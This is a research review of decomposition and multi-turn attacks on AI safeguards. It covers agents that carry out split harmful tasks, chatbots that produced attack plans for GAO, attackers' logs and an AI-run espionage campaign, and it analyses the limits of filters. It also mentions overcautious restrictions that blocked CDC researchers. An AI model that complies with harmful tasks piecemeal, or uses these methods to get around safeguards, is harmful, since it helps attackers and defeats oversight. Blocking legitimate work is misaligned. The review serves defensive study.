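Agents make decomposition more direct because they can carry out the parts as well as describe them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated office with databases, messaging and file storage. The tasks included stealing data, altering financial records and tampering with audit logs. Each agent received every task twice, once as a single request and once as a series of smaller ones. The researchers cleared the conversation after each smaller request, so the agent could see its earlier actions only through changes in the simulated office.

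Six of the agents, including versions based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the tasks in parts, they refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks, and the share they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0% when the tasks were split.

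This evidence is among the best on recent models because it depends less on judging text. Three quarters of the checks were fixed rules that tested for a concrete change, such as a new row in a database. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check.

Agents usually failed at divided tasks because they made mistakes. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. Defenders can't rely on such mistakes continuing as agents improve.

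To confirm that the tasks needed a capable model, the researchers also gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that never refuses. It completed none of them, so someone with only that model could have benefited from using a safeguarded one.

Some of the parts only looked harmless. The researchers had rewritten them to hide their purpose, and three separate safety classifiers then labelled about 97% of all the parts as harmless. The results therefore reflect two weaknesses in agents, which don't connect separate requests and don't always notice what a single request will do.

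### What happens in ordinary conversation?

People often break a problem into several questions or ask in their own language, and neither requires technical skill. Chan and colleagues, who developed HarmScore, combined the two. They had a model divide harmful requests into three questions each, asked each question in six languages, and kept the most useful replies. Across four sets of harmful requests, GPT-4o's average harmful compliance rose from 9.2% to 55.5%. The increase was 30 percentage points for Qwen2-72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

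Most of the effect came from dividing the request. On one of the four sets, harmful compliance was 11.5% when the researchers used six languages but left the request whole, 43.0% when they divided it into three questions in English only, and 56.0% when they used three questions in six languages. GPT-4o refused 81% of the undivided requests but only 1.5% of the divided ones, even counting partial refusals.

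Asking five questions raised harmful compliance further, to 69.0%, but the HarmScore fell slightly, from 0.779 to 0.732. Chan and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the extra questions brought in irrelevant material.

Not all of the study's questions were harmless. In a published example, a later question is a direct request for instructions to make the dangerous substance. The study therefore shows both that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one and that GPT-4o failed to refuse some plainly harmful questions when they came as part of a series.

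Language had been a larger weakness in earlier models. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts in English, but to about 6% on average in the other languages and 12.7% in Bengali. Safety training had been mostly in English, and its effect did not fully carry over to other languages. A speaker of one of these languages could therefore get a harmful answer without trying to avoid a refusal.

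Refusals may not carry over fully between different wordings in English either. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024). They started with 100 harmful questions that GPT-4o would not answer and produced about 1,000 naturally worded related questions for each. For 89 of the 100, at least one related question got a harmful answer.

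That figure sounds worse than it is, because one success in 1,000 attempts was enough. If a model had only a 0.1% chance of answering each question, at least one of 1,000 would succeed about 63% of the time. On average, about 36 of every 1,000 related questions (3.6%) succeeded. Only 8 of the original questions had 100 or more related questions that succeeded.

Still, the successes came from changing the wording, not just from luck over repeated attempts. When the researchers put each original question to GPT-4o 100 times, they got a harmful answer for only 3 of the 100 questions. Simple paraphrases succeeded at least once for 67 of the original questions, and the related questions did better partly because they contained details from harmful answers that another model had already written. An ordinary person might not know those details, so the result is better evidence of gaps in refusal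 training than of what people would come across by accident.

Conversations also give a model more chances to fail. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) compared a single request for a harmful result with a conversation that worked towards the same result in about four steps. They used 132 harmful scenarios, with another language model playing the user.

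| Model | Harm score, one request | Harm score, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 86.4% |

GPT-5-mini did much better than the two small open-weight models, but it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only single requests.

The decline can continue over dozens of answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open-weight models talk to copies of themselves that kept pursuing a harmful goal. The models' first answers were safe 85% to 100% of the time. By the sixth answer, this rate had fallen to between 38% and 61%, and by the fifty-first to between 15% and 44%.

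Later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became less openly harmful while the model's answers became more openly harmful. This suggests that the earlier exchanges influenced the model, since the latest message alone would have led to safer answers. But the same automated classifier judged both the messages and the answers, and it could have missed a harmful purpose in an innocent-looking follow-up. The study also used only two harmful prompts, and its largest model has 26 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the leading commercial models.

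When a model fails in a long conversation, it does so despite having access to everything the user has said, which is the information it would need to refuse. With decomposition, the user asks harmless questions in separate conversations, so the model may answer each one correctly by its own rules and still help the user put together a harmful answer.

### Would it help a real person?

The main evidence for biology comes from multiple-choice questions, which are an imperfect substitute for a harmful task. Choosing one of four answers is easier than producing one. An attacker can also use the options to decide what to ask about, but someone working on a real problem would have no such list. In one of Brown and colleagues' published examples, each sub-question is about one of the listed answers.

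Brown and colleagues have some evidence that their questions measure real ability. Across ten models, scores on the questions closely followed general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the benchmark the team started from. But a model can be good at biology questions without being able to guide someone through a laboratory procedure. The tests with code and office systems avoid this problem because they require a complete result, but they provide little evidence about biology.

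A more serious objection is that a search engine might help just as much, because textbooks and websites often answer the same harmless questions that a safeguarded model will. Brown and colleagues filtered their questions against weak models, but not against what a person could find online. Guo, Xu and Ritter kept only scenarios that should require more help than a web search, but a language model made that judgement and the researchers reviewed it. Neither study measured how far people could get with a search engine.

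A model may still save people time or explain things they would not have understood from a website. In the two trials with novices, access to a model led to large gains on computer-based tasks but no clear gain in the laboratory. Neither trial tested decomposition, and the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, so its participants had less need to split their questions.

Someone must also ask the right questions and combine the answers correctly. If a task needs five answers and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59% (0.9⁵). The person also has to notice when an answer is wrong or a step is missing, which many novices in the laboratory trial failed to do.

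Planning the questions may be less of an obstacle. In Brown and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote useful sub-questions for problems it couldn't solve, so an attacker doesn't need to know the answer to ask about its parts. The researchers suggest that a weak model can serve as an imperfect substitute for a person with limited expertise. The model might be better than a novice at combining technical answers, or worse at recognising that something is missing.

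As open-weight models improve, they should get better at this work and make fewer of the mistakes that a novice would make alone. They will also be able to answer more of the questions without help, which leaves less for the safeguarded model to add. Decomposition therefore gives the most uplift when the attacker's model can combine the answers but can't produce them itself.

For computer tasks, the attacker may not have to combine anything. In the simulated office, each part the agent completed changed a file or record, so the harmful result was in place once the agent finished the last part.

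## What have tests of public chatbots and records of real misuse shown?

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, got plans for attacks from the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested the public versions, with the companies' filters and account checks in place, whereas many laboratory studies test a model without some of those protections.

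GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that the investigators chose after talking to experts. One was a home-made bomb meant to kill many people, and the other an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. They tested each chatbot once and did not reveal which one produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

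All four chatbots suggested a method and a location in less than 12 hours. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans included only a season. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged them viable. Experts also advised investigators on which parts they could check safely, so GAO's judgment was based partly on expert opinion.

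Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that investigators found some mistakes in the plans when they visited the sites. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and in another, high walls would have hidden the targets. An attacker who visited the sites could have noticed these errors too.

At some point, every platform refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past these safeguards each time with well-known techniques. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked the investigators' account only after supplying the information. Another erased part of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake.

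GAO's requests set off safeguards, so they can't all have looked harmless. GAO kept its methods secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how much it relied on jailbreaks and how much on splitting up the task. In its reply, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

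### Did the chatbots add anything?

The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information was not new. In GAO's view, the chatbots added speed by turning the information into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The time saved is an estimate because, as the companies objected, GAO had no control group using a search engine.

The estimate is plausible, since planning is mostly desk work and the trials with novices found that models helped most with computer tasks. But people with a plan may still be unable to build a working bomb, and GAO's test did not measure how many could.

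Four successes in four tests are also weak evidence of how often such attempts would work. If each chatbot had a 50% chance of producing a plan, GAO would have got all four plans about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and with a 70% chance, about 24% of the time. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The results may also be out of date. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which the company considers lower-risk and moderates differently. The test is good evidence that a persistent person could get past the safeguards in place in spring 2026, but it isn't enough to rank the chatbots or estimate how much more dangerous they would make a particular attacker.

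### Cisco's tests of biological-weapons questions

Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, reported a similar weakness in biology. Its researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. That article summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026. The Next Web doesn't report how detailed the information was or whether the researchers could have found it elsewhere.

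The Next Web's headline also gives a success rate of 88%, which is misleading. The figure appears to come from a broader Cisco study from May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models on many kinds of harmful or unwanted content. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. So the 88% is the worst result for any model on a general test, not the share of questions about biological weapons that chatbots answered.

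The May study is more useful for what it shows about measurement. Conley and Chang gave each model 2,006 single prompts, and also made 6,986 attacks across all the models in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. Three of the models did much worse in conversation:

| Model | Successful attacks, single prompts | Successful attacks, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
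| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

On single prompts, Claude and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe, but in conversation GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often. Amazon's three Nova models, however, resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts, and the success rate against Nova Lite was 35 percentage points lower in conversation. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversation by 45 percentage points, although users of a product built on the model might not know whether reasoning is on.

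Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds, so the rates may overstate what an ordinary user could get. On single prompts, the models' weakest areas included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which have little to do with weapons. Cisco also has a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses in AI systems. But the main pattern matches academic studies of long conversations, in which models that refused a single harmful request often complied over several turns.

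The *Journal* investigation also found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. The Next Web mentions no attack that followed. It does report a drawback of stricter limits, since Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

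### What attackers' own logs show

Attackers' own records are better evidence of how people misuse models. Coding assistants often log prompts on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers accidentally exposed these logs online, and that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected and analysed them. Talos's findings, published in August 2026, cover users of several leading companies' tools.

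Talos found that some attackers had divided risky work between separate sessions and files. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer networks without human supervision. Its operators split each break-in among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models objected. These real attacks resemble Kothamasu and colleagues' simulated office, where agents refused whole tasks but carried out the parts.

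Many attackers only had to give the model an innocent explanation for their request, which it accepted without proof. The table shows how five of the cases turned out.

| Who used the model | What they wanted | What the model supplied | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with little programming knowledge | Software to overwhelm other computers with traffic | A basic version, before the model began to object | A tool they probably couldn't have written, but struggled to improve |
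| The operators of Hephaestus | Automated break-ins | Small parts of each break-in | Several successful break-ins |
| Someone attacking apps on Telegram, a messaging service | Weaknesses to exploit | Objections from a safeguarded model, then full help from one without safeguards | Theft of one app's database, with more than 1,300 users |
| A fairly junior security tester, possibly working without permission | Working passwords for a website | A password-guessing tool, which the model also ran | About 1.9 million guesses and no successful login |
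| Someone trying to avoid paying for online services | Free access to live-camera video and AI models | Most of the technical work, in more than 4,200 actions | Access to camera recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |

The Telegram case shows the limits of protecting one model when others are available. The safeguarded model's refusals delayed the attack, since the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, but the attacker then switched to another model and got the work done.

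Talos's conclusion that safeguards gave little protection is broadly fair, but some of its cases are more mixed. Models sometimes asked for proof of permission, and one declined to make a form for stealing login details. Another refused to run attack software against a live website without written authorisation. However, these refusals were inconsistent or came after the model had already supplied something useful.

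The sample also over-represents cases where safeguards failed, because someone who gave up after a refusal would have had no attack project to leave exposed, while someone who got help might have had months of files. The logs come from people who failed to protect their own data, so more careful attackers may behave differently.

The models' usefulness depended heavily on the user's skill. Novices could get a working program but often couldn't fix or extend it. Skilled users got much more capable systems, perhaps because they knew what to ask for and could recognise a bad answer. The model probably helped them more by saving labour than by supplying knowledge they lacked. Saving labour can still make an attacker more dangerous, because the same person can attack more targets.

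Even detailed records can leave the model's contribution unclear. In one case, an attacker secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers and had an AI assistant working elsewhere on the same servers. None of the conversations Talos recovered linked the assistant to the mining software. In another case, Talos found files stolen from 54 targets and the attacker's standing instructions for an AI assistant, but no conversations. The instructions show that the attacker used AI, but not how much of the program the attacker could have written alone.

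Refusing every such request would also block legitimate security research. Some users in the logs appeared to be researchers who had permission to look for security flaws and wanted to report them. Their requests could look much like an attacker's, and the model usually couldn't check who had permission.

### An espionage campaign built from small tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic described a more organised case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected the campaign that September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

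The attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking technical tasks and misled it about their purpose. Claude examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Claude seems to have mainly contributed labour and speed. The state-backed group probably had people who could have done the same work more slowly, and it relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. Its findings sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information presented as secret.

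This is strong evidence that attackers use decomposition outside the laboratory, but it comes from one company's account of its own product. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check it. The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret because it measures Claude's share of the work, not uplift. If the group could have done every step without Claude, the model saved time but did not make a new kind of attack possible.

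### The Las Vegas explosion and other violence

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. The driver, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, had shot himself just before the explosion. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT a series of separate questions while preparing, including some about explosives, firearms and fireworks.

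OpenAI said that ChatGPT's replies had contained information already available on the internet and warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The sheriff said he knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device.

The case shows that people preparing for violence do ask chatbots about separate parts of a plan. It is much weaker evidence that the answers made a difference, because the driver had military training and could probably have found the same answers with a search engine. Some of the questions were openly about explosives rather than harmless-looking, so the case is only partly an example of decomposition.

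In later cases, authorities say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News. It also reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model and failed. These reports establish that people sought AI's help with violence, but not how the shootings would have gone without it. The missile case also shows that a determined user can get a model's help and still fail.

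### What the records leave out

The distillation allegations that Anthropic and US agencies made in 2026 add little to these records. If true, they show that outsiders can collect a model's answers in bulk, but not that the outsiders were seeking harmful capabilities.

None of these sources can show how common misuse is. The known cases came to light because an attacker made a mistake, a company noticed suspicious activity or somebody carried out an attack. Someone who asks harmless questions through several accounts and combines the answers privately may go unnoticed, even if every company involved monitors its accounts. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer leaves no record with a provider.

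Ten known cases could be half of all misuse or 1% of it. A fall in known cases after a company introduces a safeguard would also be hard to interpret, because attackers might have given up, moved to another model or become better at hiding. The records also miss most people who abandoned a harmful plan after a refusal, so they can undercount a safeguard's successes as well as its failures.

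## Can a defence that judges one prompt at a time be enough?

A defence that judges one prompt at a time can keep most forbidden answers out of a model's output, but it can't stop people from working out a forbidden answer from permitted ones. Part of the reason is mathematical, and tests of real filters give some idea of how much this limitation matters.

### Filtering by form and filtering by meaning

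*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a rule that sorts all possible texts into permitted and forbidden. The filter passes permitted texts unchanged and replaces forbidden ones with something harmless, such as a refusal.

A *syntactic* filter judges a text by its form, for example by blocking anything that contains a word from a fixed list. A *semantic* filter judges meaning, such as whether a text explains how to commit a crime. Checking for listed words is easy, but a harmful text can avoid them all and a harmless one can contain several. Providers therefore often use semantic filters, which are usually language models themselves.

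Glukhov and colleagues argue that no semantic filter can be right every time. They begin with computer programs, which language models can read and write. Suppose a provider wants to block programs that destroy a user's files. The filter has to predict whether each program will do so. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can tell correctly for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

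For example, a program that does a long calculation and then deletes the user's files is harmful only if the calculation finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Questions like this, which no procedure can answer in every case, are called *undecidable*.

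The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply in practice. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program, and people find antivirus software useful even though it makes mistakes. A filter could block every harmful program by blocking everything it couldn't verify, but it would also block many harmless ones.

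### Answers in disguise

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which works for texts of limited length. A cipher changes a text in a way that anyone who knows the cipher can reverse. They reason that an encrypted copy of a forbidden text should also be forbidden if the reader can decrypt it. They assume that the model can apply any reversible change a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which changes the user can reverse.

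A filter that sees only the model's output would then have to block everything or nothing. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some cipher turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter can't rule out that the permitted text is an encoded version of the forbidden one, so it has to block the permitted text too.

This proof sets an extreme standard, under which a filter must block a weather forecast because it could conceivably be a coded recipe. A practical filter only has to estimate how likely that is. The user must also tell the model which cipher to use, so a filter that reads the request together with the answer may detect the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover input filters, but they point out that predicting the result of complicated instructions raises the problem with programs again.

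Disguising an answer can also make it much worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports tests of two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with hard multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper warns that this difference between the attacks suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

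*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using cryptography, for filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Its theorem relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which hide a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing time. A fast filter doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it can't distinguish a harmful prompt hidden this way from an innocent one, but the slower model can open the puzzle and answer.

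If time-lock puzzles exist, the theorem shows that some model would be vulnerable in this way, but not that any current model is. It also applies only to filters that read the prompt alone. Anthropic's newer safeguards include a probe that reads the protected model's internal states, so it can use the results of computation that a separate, faster filter couldn't perform. The theorem doesn't show that this approach must fail, and Glukhov and colleagues' proofs don't cover internal states either.

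### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

In decomposition, the filter never has a forbidden answer to catch, disguised or not. Glukhov and colleagues called the technique "mosaic prompts" in 2023 and described it with a formula:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

Here w is a forbidden text, e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces of it, and S is the structure that joins them. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary software, so it is reasonable for a model to help programmers write them. If someone asks for each function in a separate conversation, the filter checks one piece at a time and never has access to S.

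A more accurate filter that judges one prompt at a time wouldn't help, because the filter already classifies each piece correctly. This applies to both syntactic and semantic filters. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, where robots that may not harm people end up poisoning someone because each performs one innocent-looking step.

A user can build any forbidden text from permitted pieces, since a useful model has to write single letters. But someone who can arrange letters into the right answer already knows the answer. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the user has to know the structure and which pieces to request, so the practical risk varies from case to case. It depends on how much the permitted pieces teach someone who doesn't already know the answer.

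### Measuring what the answers give away

In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Let p_before be the probability that an inferential adversary gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before questioning the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

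The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence has grown. Multiplying it by p_after reduces the score if the adversary still thinks the correct answer is unlikely. The table gives four examples, using natural logarithms.

| Probability before | Probability after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
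| 0.001 | 0.9 | 6.80 | 6.12 |

The probability rises ninefold in both of the first two rows, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score. But only the adversary in the first row ends up likely to choose the correct answer, and the leakage there is about 100 times higher. An adversary who becomes confident in a wrong answer adds nothing to the risk, and the measure doesn't count this as a failure of the defence.

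As the last row shows, the score is very high when the adversary was almost sure of a wrong answer and then corrected it. A few such questions can raise average leakage a lot, so it is hard to tell from the average how often an adversary would succeed.

### Why limiting leakage makes a model less useful

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting leakage directly, an idea they adapt from privacy research. Organisations once tried to protect people in published data by removing their names, but others could still identify individuals by combining the remaining details. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much a data release can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise.

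The equivalent for a language model would keep the expected leakage from each exchange below a small amount, ε. The limit would have to hold for every forbidden question and for adversaries with different prior knowledge. Over k separate exchanges,

total leakage ≤ kε + D,

where D allows for connections between the answers. It is zero if the answers are independent of one another, given what the adversary believed at the start. Even then, the permitted total grows with every question, so a provider that expects many questions has to make ε very small.

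To show what such a defence might look like, Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that sometimes returns the model's answer and otherwise returns an empty reply. The probability of a real answer is

t = ε / L,

where L is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. (If L is smaller than ε, the system always answers.)

Suppose L is 2, about the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the provider wants to keep total leakage below 0.5 over ten questions. If D is zero, each exchange may leak up to 0.05, so t is 0.05/2, or 2.5%, and the system would answer one question in 40. If empty replies are worthless, honest users lose 97.5% of the model's usefulness on any question the system covers.

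A better defence might lose less, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every defence that keeps leakage below ε. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two amounts. One reflects how far the user's question differs from the adversary's, and the other measures how much the answers support permitted conclusions. Someone planning a holiday might lose nothing, while a vaccine researcher who needs nearly the same facts as an attacker could lose a great deal.

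No provider could apply this defence exactly, because that would require listing every forbidden question, knowing what each adversary already believes and finding the most revealing answer to any possible prompt. The proof is useful mainly because it rules out a defence that keeps shared facts from attackers while giving them freely to everyone else. It doesn't show how much a particular filter must reduce the model's usefulness.

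### How well do filters recognise decomposed questions?

Glukhov and colleagues also tested decomposition against a filtered model. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, served as adversaries and questioned a larger one. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, checked every prompt and answer. The test used multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions that the filter had labelled unsafe. For comparison, the adversaries also used PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps revising a prompt to get another to comply.

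| Adversary | Subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | Flags per attack, decomposition | Flags per attack, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more information than the jailbreak in all four comparisons and set off the filter less often. An attack typically took six exchanges, so even the decomposition attack flagged most often drew only about one flag in 18 exchanges. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that decomposition significantly outperformed the jailbreak, but the difference was significant in only three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which used Mistral in chemistry, decomposition's advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

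PAIR also had the harder task, because it had to get a clear answer to a question that the filter was sure to flag. The leakage score compares the adversary's final answer with its answer before any questioning, so some of the gain could come from working through the problem in stages rather than from anything the larger model revealed.

Brown and colleagues measured more directly how well the filter detected such questions. They took unsafe prompts from the biology questions they had built to be difficult and to draw refusals, and safe prompts from a benchmark that leading models answer freely. They applied the same decomposition or jailbreaks to both sets, so the filter couldn't succeed just by recognising the technique.

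They report the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for probes, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Llama Guard 3 | Decomposed questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on a fifth of the prompts | 0.76 | 0.89 |

As released, the filter did little better than chance on decomposed questions. Training it helped a lot, but the test favoured the defender because the same model wrote both the training and test prompts. A real provider wouldn't have examples from each new attacker.

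An AUC of 0.76 is too low for a filter that must rarely bother honest users. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width. A filter set to flag 1% of safe prompts would then catch about 9% of the decomposed questions. With an AUC of 0.89, it would catch about 28% of the jailbreaks.

The test was also harder than filtering ordinary traffic, because the safe prompts were about closely related subjects. A filter could more easily separate the attacker's questions from requests for recipes or holiday plans. But if it relied on that difference in subject, it would block the whole subject, including questions from students and researchers.

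A more capable filter might raise these scores, but only where a question's wording shows whether it is unsafe. Many of the "unsafe" decomposed questions are unsafe only because of the larger question they came from. If two people send the same words for different purposes, a filter that receives only those words has to treat them alike.

### What filters do well

These theorems show that some attack could succeed, but not how hard it would be to find. A filter can be valuable if it makes attackers spend a lot of time and resources searching, as Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* seem to do.

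In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit, such as explanations of secondary-school chemistry, and the kinds to forbid, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write example requests and answers of both kinds, then produces variations in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks.

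Developers train the input and output filters on these examples. The output filter rechecks the answer with each new token, so it can stop a harmful one partway through. If a new threat appears, developers can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't check the answers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

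That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration that challenged people to get the model to answer eight questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people then succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

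A real attack would be harder in some respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while an attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a provider could normally respond to an attack in progress.

The 2026 successors take much less compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs and counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

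| Design | Computing cost of the safeguards (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
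| A probe, then a stronger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last design adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The probe uses almost no compute and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models. Although nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

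Anthropic also overstates the fall in refusals. It reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first generation to 0.05% in the latest. But when the researchers measured the older design for the new paper, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

A very low average refusal rate can still mean frequent refusals for some users. If 1% of all requests concerned the sensitive sciences and all refusals were in that group, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one in 20 of those requests was refused.

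Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows why even long testing can't prove that a defence is enough. Quartz (2026) reports that government and independent testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Yet Fable 5 was offline within days, after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it returned with a new classifier that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Providers can therefore repair a filter quickly once they know about an attack, but blocking a known technique is little evidence that the filter will block the next one.

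### The cost to honest users

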